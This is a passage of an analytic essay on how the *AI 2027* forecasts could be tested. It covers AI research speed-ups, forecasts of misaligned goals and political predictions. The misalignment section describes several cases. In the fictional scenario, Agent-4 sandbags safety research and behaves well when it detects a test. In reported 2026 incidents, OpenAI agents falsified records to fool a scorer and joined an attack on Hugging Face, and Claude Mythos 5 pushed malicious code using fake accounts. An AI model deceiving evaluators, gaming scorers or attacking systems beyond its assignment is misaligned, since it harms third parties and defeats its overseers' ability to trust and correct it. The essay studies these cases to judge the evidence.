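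METR's judgement still deserves a lot of weight, because it chose its own methods and has published results that were unwelcome to AI enthusiasts, including the 2025 slowdown. But trust in the evaluator cannot replace an argument about the evidence. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine them. A critic with a different interpretation, such as Tadepalli's, cannot test it against the hidden data and can only show that the public data do not rule it out.

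In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but it told forecasters much less than the private figures would have.

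Secrecy could hide a refutation just as easily. If the speed-up faded during 2027, outsiders might see only a few disappointing releases, each with several possible explanations. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could refuse a second visit. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let some outsiders check it without revealing it to competitors.

### What could refute the feedback claim in 2027

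METR's finding that progress is twice as fast supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research, but the takeoff in *AI 2027* also requires the speed-up to keep growing as AI improves.

The next year should look different if the pace of AI progress keeps rising than if it stays constant. Suppose, for example, that progress is running at twice the old rate in October 2026, and that the pace doubles with each advance that would have taken two years at the old rate. The first such advance would take about nine months and the second about four. By October 2027, AI would have made 3.4 years' worth of progress in one year and would be moving at more than six times the old rate. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old rate, AI would have made two years' worth of progress.

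An average over the year might not distinguish 3.4 from 2, because METR's figure for the past year ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. The difference should be much clearer in the last few months, when the pace would be six times rather than two, if Anthropic has enough new models by then to measure it. The doubling rule is only an example, and a weaker loop would produce a smaller gap and take longer to test.

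| Result during 2027 | Claim it would count against | Excuse that someone should check |
|---|---|---|
| The pace returns to near the old rate although AI does more of the research | AI caused most of the speed-up in 2026 | Training compute grew more slowly than usual |
| The pace stays at about twice the old rate although AI does more of the research | The speed-up feeds on itself | The tests have become too easy to register progress |
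| The pace rises and falls with experimental compute, whatever the quality of the AI | AI labour can drive a takeoff without new chips | Better AI was the reason for buying the compute |
| AI replaces human researchers, but improves slowly outside AI research | Automated research soon leads to superintelligence | The company chose not to train for other work |

The second row describes the most useful test, because it could refute the fast takeoff without waiting for full automation. The feedback loop would not have strengthened despite ample opportunity. AI would still be useful to researchers, since discoveries get harder to find and even holding the pace at twice the old rate would take a growing contribution from AI. But that contribution would be growing only fast enough to offset the harder work, so progress would be quick but no longer accelerating.

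The last row would take longer to judge. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in December 2027, a few months without general superintelligence would be only weak evidence against the fast takeoff. The fast takeoff would be refuted if several years passed without general superintelligence while AI did all the AI research and nobody held it back, even if everything METR reported in 2026 was correct.

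None of these results would be a fair test if the people involved chose the measure after seeing them. A second assessment would need the same index, the same baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, and an assumption about task difficulty that METR fixed before seeing the new scores. Anthropic could also publish how fast its experimental compute had grown relative to the earlier trend, which would do little to help a competitor build a better model. Without that figure, Tadepalli and the forecasters would argue about the cause again, whether the pace returned to its old level or rose to six times that level.

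## Testing the forecast of misaligned goals

In *AI 2027*, rapid self-improvement leads to humans losing control only because the AIs acquire goals that their developers never intended. The authors had less basis for this part of the forecast than for the speed of progress. Lifland told AXRP that they had no model of alignment comparable to their takeoff forecast. Misalignment was the team's median view when they started, and he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well.

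### Three stages

In *AI 2027*, misalignment first appears in Agent-1, which often tells researchers what they want to hear and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed at a task. Lifland said the authors did not imagine this behavior as very conscious; training simply rewards answers that sound good.

AI 2027 next describes drives that Agent-3's developers did not intend. Agent-3 is honest only about things that the training process can check. It uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting, and early on it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer with more training, which means that Agent-3 has become either more honest or better at lying. It tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain instead of what is good, but it isn't plotting against the company.

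In September 2027, Agent-4 knows that it wants something different from OpenBrain and deliberately works against the company. It underperforms on the small share of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. It doesn't try to escape because, according to Lifland, an escaped AI could seize few chips without being noticed, so the AIs inside the companies would soon outpace it. Agent-4 gains far more by staying and appearing trustworthy.

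### The goals the authors considered

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the story, lists six kinds of goal that an AI like Agent-3 might have. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely each kind was to feature prominently. The figures add up to more than 100% because one AI can have several goals.

| Goal | Example of resulting behaviour | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
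|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written rules | Obeys a rule even when breaking it would score better | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | Follows the purpose of a rule when its wording fails | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | Counts a misleading but literally true answer as honest | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | Does whatever would score highest | 50% | 5% | 20% |
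| Stand-ins for reward | Seeks knowledge or resources for their own sake, because they usually helped in training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | Acts like an AI from science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Agent-4's goals are mostly stand-ins for reward, though Lifland recalled giving that exact outcome a probability of only 10 to 20%. All three also thought it at least 80% likely that an AI would follow different goals in different circumstances. For example, it might obey a clear prohibition but otherwise pursue reward.

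Kokotajlo illustrates stand-ins with an experiment on a tiny AI trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put it somewhere else, the AI went past it towards the corner. An AI trying to reach the cheese would have behaved the same in training as one trying to reach the corner, so the researchers could tell them apart only by building a maze in which the two goals conflicted.

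That method should also expose an AI whose goal is reward. Researchers can offer it a high score for obviously breaking the rules and see whether it accepts. The method works much less well on an AI that recognises the offer as a test and has a reason to refuse.

### When good behaviour is evidence

The results of OpenBrain's tests of Agent-3 fit three explanations. Agent-3 might have adopted the company's rules, it might behave differently once circumstances change, or it might be plotting and waiting for a chance to act. Good behaviour in tests seems unable to refute a forecast of a hostile AI that behaves well whenever people are watching.

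Whether it can depends on how often the AI would slip. Suppose an AI passes 100 tests that tempt it to misbehave, and that an AI with good goals would certainly have passed them all. Three versions of the hostile AI give very different results:

- It recognises every test. It also passes all 100, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is no evidence at all.
- It recognises 95% of tests and misbehaves in the rest. The chance of a clean record is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the record almost rules this AI out.
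- It recognises 95% of tests, but is so cautious that it misbehaves in only one in fifty of the rest. The chance of a clean record is (1 − 0.05 × 0.02)¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the record is very weak evidence.

A forecaster who won't say how often a hostile AI would give itself away has made an untestable claim. *AI 2027* is more testable because its hostile AI, Agent-4, leaves evidence. Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. *Probes*, tools that look for particular kinds of thought in a model's internal activity, also keep signalling that it is thinking about deception and takeover. Anyone who defends this scenario therefore cannot also claim that a hostile AI would leave no sign.

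The earlier stages are easier to test because the AI is not yet hiding a plan. Suppose AIs as able as Agent-3 are 90% likely to hide their failures wherever training can't check if the story is right, but 30% likely to do so under an optimistic view in which ordinary training produces the intended goals. If such AIs don't hide their failures, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and a reader who gave the story a 40% chance should lower that to about 9%. If they do, the reader should raise it to about 67%.

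But another rival to the story, which could be called the careless view, is that AI will be reckless or fixated on its score without ever forming a plan against its makers. Hidden failures are also about 90% likely on this view, so finding them would not favour the story over it. The incidents of 2026 have to be judged against both this view and the optimistic one.

### OpenAI's agents and the scorer

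In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skill, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own work. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated reason was always to fool the scorer, never people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

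The careless view predicts this incident at least as well as the story does. Agent-4 depends on its makers' trust, so it would have avoided an attack this likely to be noticed. The incident is good evidence against the optimistic view, and it fits the story's second stage. It is also some evidence that these agents had not reached the third stage, though AI doesn't reach that stage in the story until September 2027.

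One finding fits simple score-seeking less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and many joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers", even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment. The copies of Agent-4 in the story also pursue their group's interests. But many of the agents that took these risks believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, so they had little to lose. I think the finding slightly favours the story. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse, which would have been much more useful for separating the two views.

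### Claude Mythos 5 and the people it thought were simulated

That same month, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

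Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

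Ignorance therefore can't be the whole explanation, but recklessness could be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had already attributed four other break-ins to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour stopping, but these tended to favour carrying on with the task. Kokotajlo's supplement had predicted something similar. As part of his case for distorted goals, which he thought the most likely of the six, he argued that training would probably reward an AI for believing whatever was convenient. So the incident supports the second stage of the story over the view that AI merely makes random errors.

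Mythos 5's behaviour does not support the third stage of the forecast, because it behaved badly when it thought it was in a test, whereas Agent-4 behaves well when it recognises one.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other break-in as serious as the four. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than a full review would be, because Claude itself reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search was also for break-ins, so it could not show whether a model had quietly done bad work on safety research.

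### Better behaviour, or better guesses?

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and their output more often included statements that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

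Runs in which a model voices no suspicion of being tested could help show whether suspicion explains a drop in attacks. Suppose an older model attacked in 40% of runs and a newer one in 5%. If suspicion were the whole explanation, the newer model should still attack in about 40% of the runs where it voices none. Even ten such runs would be informative, since the chance of seeing no attack in any of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. However, a model may suspect a test without saying so, which weakens the comparison.

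Until someone settles that question, the improvement does little to distinguish the story from its rivals. On the careless view, companies that train against reckless behaviour should get less of it, and in the story, Agent-3's recorded dishonesty falls too. The improvement also isn't universal, since AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

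Even a harmless model that has been through thousands of tests will probably learn to recognise them, so suspicion of being tested is not a sign of hostility. Suspicion does make good behaviour less informative, as in the example of the hostile AI that recognises every test. Bad behaviour keeps most of its value as evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat it as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

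The most direct check on Agent-4's kind of misbehaviour came in April 2026. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. Two of the models often refused to help, but they did so openly rather than secretly sabotaging the work. This result counts against the view that AI was already working against its makers, but it hardly counts against *AI 2027*, in which no AI does so until more than a year later.

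### What would count against the claim

The careless view and the story should come apart as AI approaches Agent-4's ability. On the careless view, misbehaviour stays clumsy and tied to the task at hand. In the story, it becomes rarer, better hidden and more concerned with what happens after the task is over. Several findings about AI that can do most AI research would lower confidence in the story:

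- The AI is as honest about things its training could not check as about things it could. Testers could find out by asking questions whose answers they know but the training process had no way to grade. This would answer the question OpenBrain never settles, whether Agent-3 is more honest or just better at lying.
- It still reasons in readable English, the reasoning matches what it does, and no plan against its makers appears there.
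- Investigators trace serious misbehaviour to a particular fault in training, and correcting the fault also stops the misbehaviour in situations that the correction did not cover. METR has asked companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them, as The Decoder reports.
- Probes with a known error rate find no sign of hostile plans.

The last of these would be the most convincing, but it needs much better tools. In the story, the probes detect Agent-4's thoughts but give so many false alarms that OpenBrain can dismiss them. If a probe goes off for 90% of hostile AIs and 50% of harmless ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises a reader's estimate that an AI is hostile from 30% to only 44%. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 8%.

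The probe would have to catch about 98% of hostile AIs for its silence to bring that reader's estimate below 1%, even if its false alarms fell to 5%. Researchers could measure the catch rate by training AIs to have a hidden bad goal and asking a separate team to find it. To be 95% confident of a catch rate above 98%, the team would need to find about 150 such goals in a row. AISI has used this kind of exercise to compare ten ways of detecting AI that deliberately underperforms. However, a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that grew during training, so a perfect score would still leave some doubt.

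Present methods fall well short of this. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* called tests for signs of misalignment "still nascent" in November 2025. Nine months later, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the OpenAI agents' actions and reasoning, but these were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't run their own tests on it.

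They could at least read the agents' reasoning. If companies switch to reasoning that people can't read before anyone has built a reliable probe, outsiders will have little evidence except behaviour, and a hostile AI that recognised when it was being tested would behave like a harmless one.

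## Political predictions, and forecasts that change what they predict

In *AI 2027*, humans lose control partly because of decisions people make. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese company is only two months behind. The committee includes government officials because Washington has tightened its control over the leading company, out of concern about misalignment, job losses and the company's power. By December 2026, the predicted dates for several of the political developments leading up to the vote had passed.

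### Rivals, China and the Pentagon

In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the real lead among the top American companies was zero to two months. A reader complained that they had not named the leading company, and doubted there was one, since each company had become best at different things.

Some critics had expected a closer race from the start. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, predicted fiercer competition. Replying to critics, the forecasters argued that even a short lead becomes a large one during a fast takeoff. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a company one month behind is missing more than four years of progress at the old pace.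 That is a good reason to think a small lead could matter later, but the prediction of a long lead in 2025 was still wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the closer race was probably foreseeable. OpenAI had led mainly because it was first to use much more computing power, so a forecaster who expected its rivals to catch up on chips should have expected them to catch up on models too.

In the story, China's leader commits to a national AI programme in mid-2026. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into one group, with a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant that receives over 80% of new chips. Lifland and colleagues called this prediction a miss in August. In December, Nardo (2026) pointed out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still competed independently. The forecasters thought that two numbers from the same passage held up better. China's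 predicted 12% share of AI computing power was still reasonable, in their view, and its predicted lag of about six months was basically right.

In the story, the Department of Defense also quietly gives OpenBrain more contracts for hacking, data analysis and research in late 2026. In reality, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

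The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic contradicts the friendly contracts in the story's late 2026, but it resembles the struggle for control a year later. In the story's October 2027, officials worry that OpenBrain's aims may diverge from those of the United States, and they consider replacing its chief executive. The appeals court accepted a similar argument, that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In April 2026 *AI 2027 tracker*, the consultant's record of 53 predictions, described relations between the Pentagon and AI companies as ahead of the story's schedule. A grader who counts the dispute as an early success should also count the missing cooperation as a failure, unless the Pentagon turns out to have grown close to one of Anthropic's rivals.

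### Does distillation count as theft?

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the story, credited it with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", one of Anthropic's models. Because he wrote "something like", a grader has to decide how similar the two events must be. The theft of Agent-2 shows how much the grade can depend on that decision.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In the story, Chinese spies instead use an insider's credentials to copy a model's weights, in pieces of about 100 gigabytes from some 25 servers, in under two hours.

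| What the prediction is taken to mean | Verdict on the accusations |
|---|---|
| By the end of February 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of the best American model | Outside the prediction, which is still open |
| China takes abilities from American models without permission | Fulfilled, if the accusations are true |
| China stays close to the leader by taking from American companies | Partly fulfilled, depending on how much distillation helped |

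The evidence for the last reading is mixed. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official called distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation mostly could not replace the theft in the plot, which gives one way to choose between the readings. A company can distil only a model whose answers it can collect, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret. The theft gives China a secret model overnight and leads the President to order cyberattacks in return. Distillation would help China follow the public models, which is much less useful if the best ones stay inside the company.

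The accusations therefore fall outside the prediction of a theft. They slightly support the broader assumption that China can stay close by drawing on American work, but the forecasters deserve little credit even for that. OpenAI had publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, before the story came out, so people with very different views of AI could have expected more such accusations.

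The theft will be hard to grade in March 2027, because a company might keep it secret. Suppose a theft by then is 70% likely if the story's view of Chinese spying is right and 10% likely if a rival view is right. Suppose also that the public would hear of 40% of such thefts by the time of grading. The chance of no public report is 72% on the first view and 96% on the second. A reader who initially gave the story's view a 30% chance should lower that only to 24% if no theft is reported, but raise it to 75% if one is.

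### Are these forecasters worse at politics?

Nardo argues that a few people became known for forecasting AI because they took straight lines on graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, which gave them an advantage over other forecasters. But no graph shows how Democrats will view the risks of AI, who will shape President Trump's views or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo thinks such questions will increasingly decide how AI goes, so a good record of predicting the technology will matter less.

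The record fits this reasonably well. In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, as in *AI 2027*, the technical claims have mostly been more accurate than the political ones. An exchange from spring 2025 also shows that a recent political event can be of little use to a forecaster. Harms doubted that the Trump administration would have a sane, predictable AI policy. The *AI 2027* team replied that the administration had just stopped Nvidia from selling H20 chips to China, which suggested that it could take good advice on AI. In July the administration let Nvidia resume those sales.

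Still, the sample is small, and the 2021 scenario did predict American restrictions on selling chips to China. *AI 2027 tracker* seems to conflict with Nardo, since it found security and governance predictions coming true early while capabilities ran late. But its leading example is an AI that found thousands of software flaws. That is a technical achievement with political consequences, and it doesn't show that anyone foresaw what a government would do.

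Nardo's other evidence is weaker. He notes that *AI 2027* is less precise than the 2021 scenario, because it gives probability distributions and more than one possible course of events, even though a team spent months on it and looked only about two years ahead. He takes this as a sign that the forecasters' advantage is running out, but they may only have become more careful.

### Which political misses matter

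A poor political record would do little harm to the forecast if its main conclusions did not depend on politics. Some of them do.

| Claim in the story | Position in December 2026 | What a miss would change |
|---|---|---|
| One American company is well ahead | Wrong so far | Who has to agree to a slowdown, and who ends up with power |
| China merges its AI laboratories | Wrong so far | Little, if another rival is close behind |
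| The Pentagon and the leading company work closely together | Contradicted by the dispute with Anthropic | Little, unless the government also slows development |
| The United States and China make no deal before the crisis | Open | The date of superintelligence and the chance of keeping control |

The close American race is the most important miss so far. In the story, a single committee can slow down the leading project, and in the slowdown ending the government then gives that project most of its rivals' computing power. If four companies were almost level, one company's pause would mostly benefit the other three. Lifland told AXRP that a government could still help a favoured company crush competitors of nearly equal ability. Without a favourite, the companies' AIs might have a wider variety of goals, some aligned and some not. The close race therefore makes the story's hopeful ending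 harder to reach, but it also makes rule by one company less likely.

China's failure to centralise does not make the forecast of lost control much less credible. In the story, the committee votes to continue because a competitor is close behind, and that competitor could equally be an American company. Political events would make the forecast much less credible only if governments did something the story says they won't, such as agreeing to stop and checking that the other side has stopped.

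### Forecasts with a condition attached

The AI Futures Project avoids predicting whether governments will slow AI development. The dates it has given since August 2026 assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government pause would therefore leave these forecasts untested rather than refuted.

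A forecast of what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down is useful to a government deciding whether to do so. But if the forecast fails, the forecaster can claim that the condition wasn't met, so its wording matters. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. That could count as a deliberate slowdown, or as fast development followed by a slow launch. A war over Taiwan would slow AI even though nobody had chosen to slow it.

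To explain why their median date was later than their most likely date, the forecasters imagined a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A condition loose enough for any of them to void the forecast would therefore leave it untested about two-thirds of the time.

Forecasters should therefore write down the condition, with a threshold and a judge, before anyone knows the result. For example, the condition could count as failed if a law or an agreement kept the leading company from training a larger model for at least three months. The judge should also be able to tell whether the condition held without looking at the outcome. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does not meet that standard, because its condition is that things go well. Lifland agreed with a description of the ending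 as a forecast of government decisions combined with some "wishcasting", or wishful forecasting, about alignment. Suppose a company paused for three months in 2027 and its AI deceived it anyway. A defender could say that the ending's condition had failed because things had not gone well. Readers cannot learn from the ending how likely a pause is to work.

Having two endings also makes it harder to say what the story rules out. The slowdown ending fits a 2031 in which humanity is alive and in charge, and the race ending fits one in which AI has killed almost everyone. A fair grader would judge only the branch that occurs and whatever the two branches share. In both, superintelligence arrives quickly, China's AI is misaligned, and the United States and China make a deal. If AI stopped improving in 2027 for technical reasons, that would contradict both branches.

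The probability of the condition is a separate forecast and needs its own grade. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that nobody slows development before 2028, and a 70% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by then if nobody does. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with a yes counting as 1 and a no as 0:

| What happens | Penalty for the 60% | Penalty for the 70% |
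|---|---|---|
| A government orders a pause | 0.36 | None, because the forecast is void |
| No slowdown, and the AI arrives | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| No slowdown, and the AI does not arrive | 0.16 | 0.49 |

A forecaster who states only the 70% chance that the AI arrives if nobody slows development isn't counted wrong for failing to foresee a pause. That is acceptable for a forecast about technology, but it doesn't support a claim to have foreseen the future as a whole. The chance that nobody slows development is 60%, so the chance that nobody does and the AI arrives is only 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

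Even a clear condition can mislead, because governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely at first, and governments would order a slowdown in 60% of fast cases and 10% of slow ones. If no slowdown comes, the chance that progress is fast falls from 50% to 31% (0.2/0.65). A forecast that assumes no slowdown can therefore be graded mostly in cases where progress is slow. Climate scientists avoid part of this problem by rescoring old projections with the emissions that occurred, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to calculate how fast AI would have advanced without a slowdown.

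Bets are one way to make both sides agree on terms. In 2025 Diego Basch bet the *AI 2027* team $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman-coder milestone by the end of 2028, and they named the judge in advance. The team complained that most offers amounted to the same bet on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. They asked for conditional bets on what else would happen if it did, which would test the scenario's political predictions separately from its timing.

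### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

Forecasts about governments are further complicated because governments can read them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described how a false belief can make itself true, which he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once.

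Merton had described the opposite case, a self-defeating prophecy, in 1936. Marx predicted that workers would become poorer, and Merton argued that socialists who spread this prediction helped workers organise and bargain for better terms, which slowed the decline Marx expected. If Merton was right, the failed prediction is weaker evidence against Marx's theory than it seems, because the theory had described what would happen to workers who did not organise.

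Critics of *AI 2027* worry that the forecast could help cause the race it predicts, by leading officials to race because they expect one. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that readers take the story as a warning about losing to China, whatever its authors intended. Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only American AI is ever aligned, so making AI safe and making America win become the same goal. Gyges cites an interview in which Vice President Vance, who had read the story, said he did not know whether the United States could pause, because China might not.

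Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny trying to produce this effect. "We hope that what we depict does not come to pass," they wrote in a footnote. The denial is believable but does not answer the charge, since Merton's depositors did not want their bank to fail either. A commenter gave Gyges a better answer, arguing that American policymakers had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade. Vance would probably have worried about China without reading the story, so his remark is little evidence that the story changed his mind. An official who had favoured restraint, read *AI 2027* and then argued for speed would be evidence of a change. The centralisation that the story predicted in China has not happened, so that part of the prophecy has not fulfilled itself.

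Gyges makes a stronger point about the plot. With an extra ending in which a Chinese company aligned its AI and an American company did not, the two goals would have been much harder to confuse.

A warning is hard to grade if it may prevent what it predicts. If OpenBrain's real counterparts read about the theft of Agent-2, improve their security and no model is stolen, the prediction will look false because people listened to it. But a forecaster whose warning was simply wrong could also claim that people listened. To tell the two cases apart, forecasters can make two forecasts at the start, one for a world that ignores the warning and one for a world that acts on it. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a theft at 70% if security stays as it is and 20% if companies can resist a determined foreign state.

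There is already some evidence of how real security compares with the story's. By mid-2026 in the story, OpenBrain is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but not against foreign states. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached even that level, because they were not secure against their own AI agents, though the companies might do better at protecting weights. If spring 2027 passes without a theft, the forecasters will need to show that security improved before they can claim their warning prevented one. Blocked attempts would support that claim, as would thefts from companies that had not improved their security.

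### A plan can fail in other ways

The group openly meant its next scenario, Plan A, to change what governments do. The announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Lifland accepted that Plan A reverses the approach of the slowdown ending, because in it the group hopes that governments will act well and forecasts how alignment research would then go.

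The plan would fail as advice if governments followed it and it did not work, for example because one country built a secret data centre that inspectors could not find, or if it worked but did more harm than another available plan. If no government adopts the plan, that does not show that it was bad advice.

The plan still contains predictions, including that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action. If governments do nothing and AI in 2035 is still far from superintelligence, that claim will have been wrong, and the case for such drastic measures weaker than it seemed. The claim that the plan is plausible enough to aim for can also turn out wrong, and critics can test it sooner. A commenter on the announcement argued that the plan relies on an unstated assumption that political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and China by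 2028. The commenter also asked why a government that believed this would leave such AI in private hands when it could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. If leaders become alarmed and seize the companies instead of negotiating with China, that will count against the plan's political plausibility, even if the deal it recommends would have worked.
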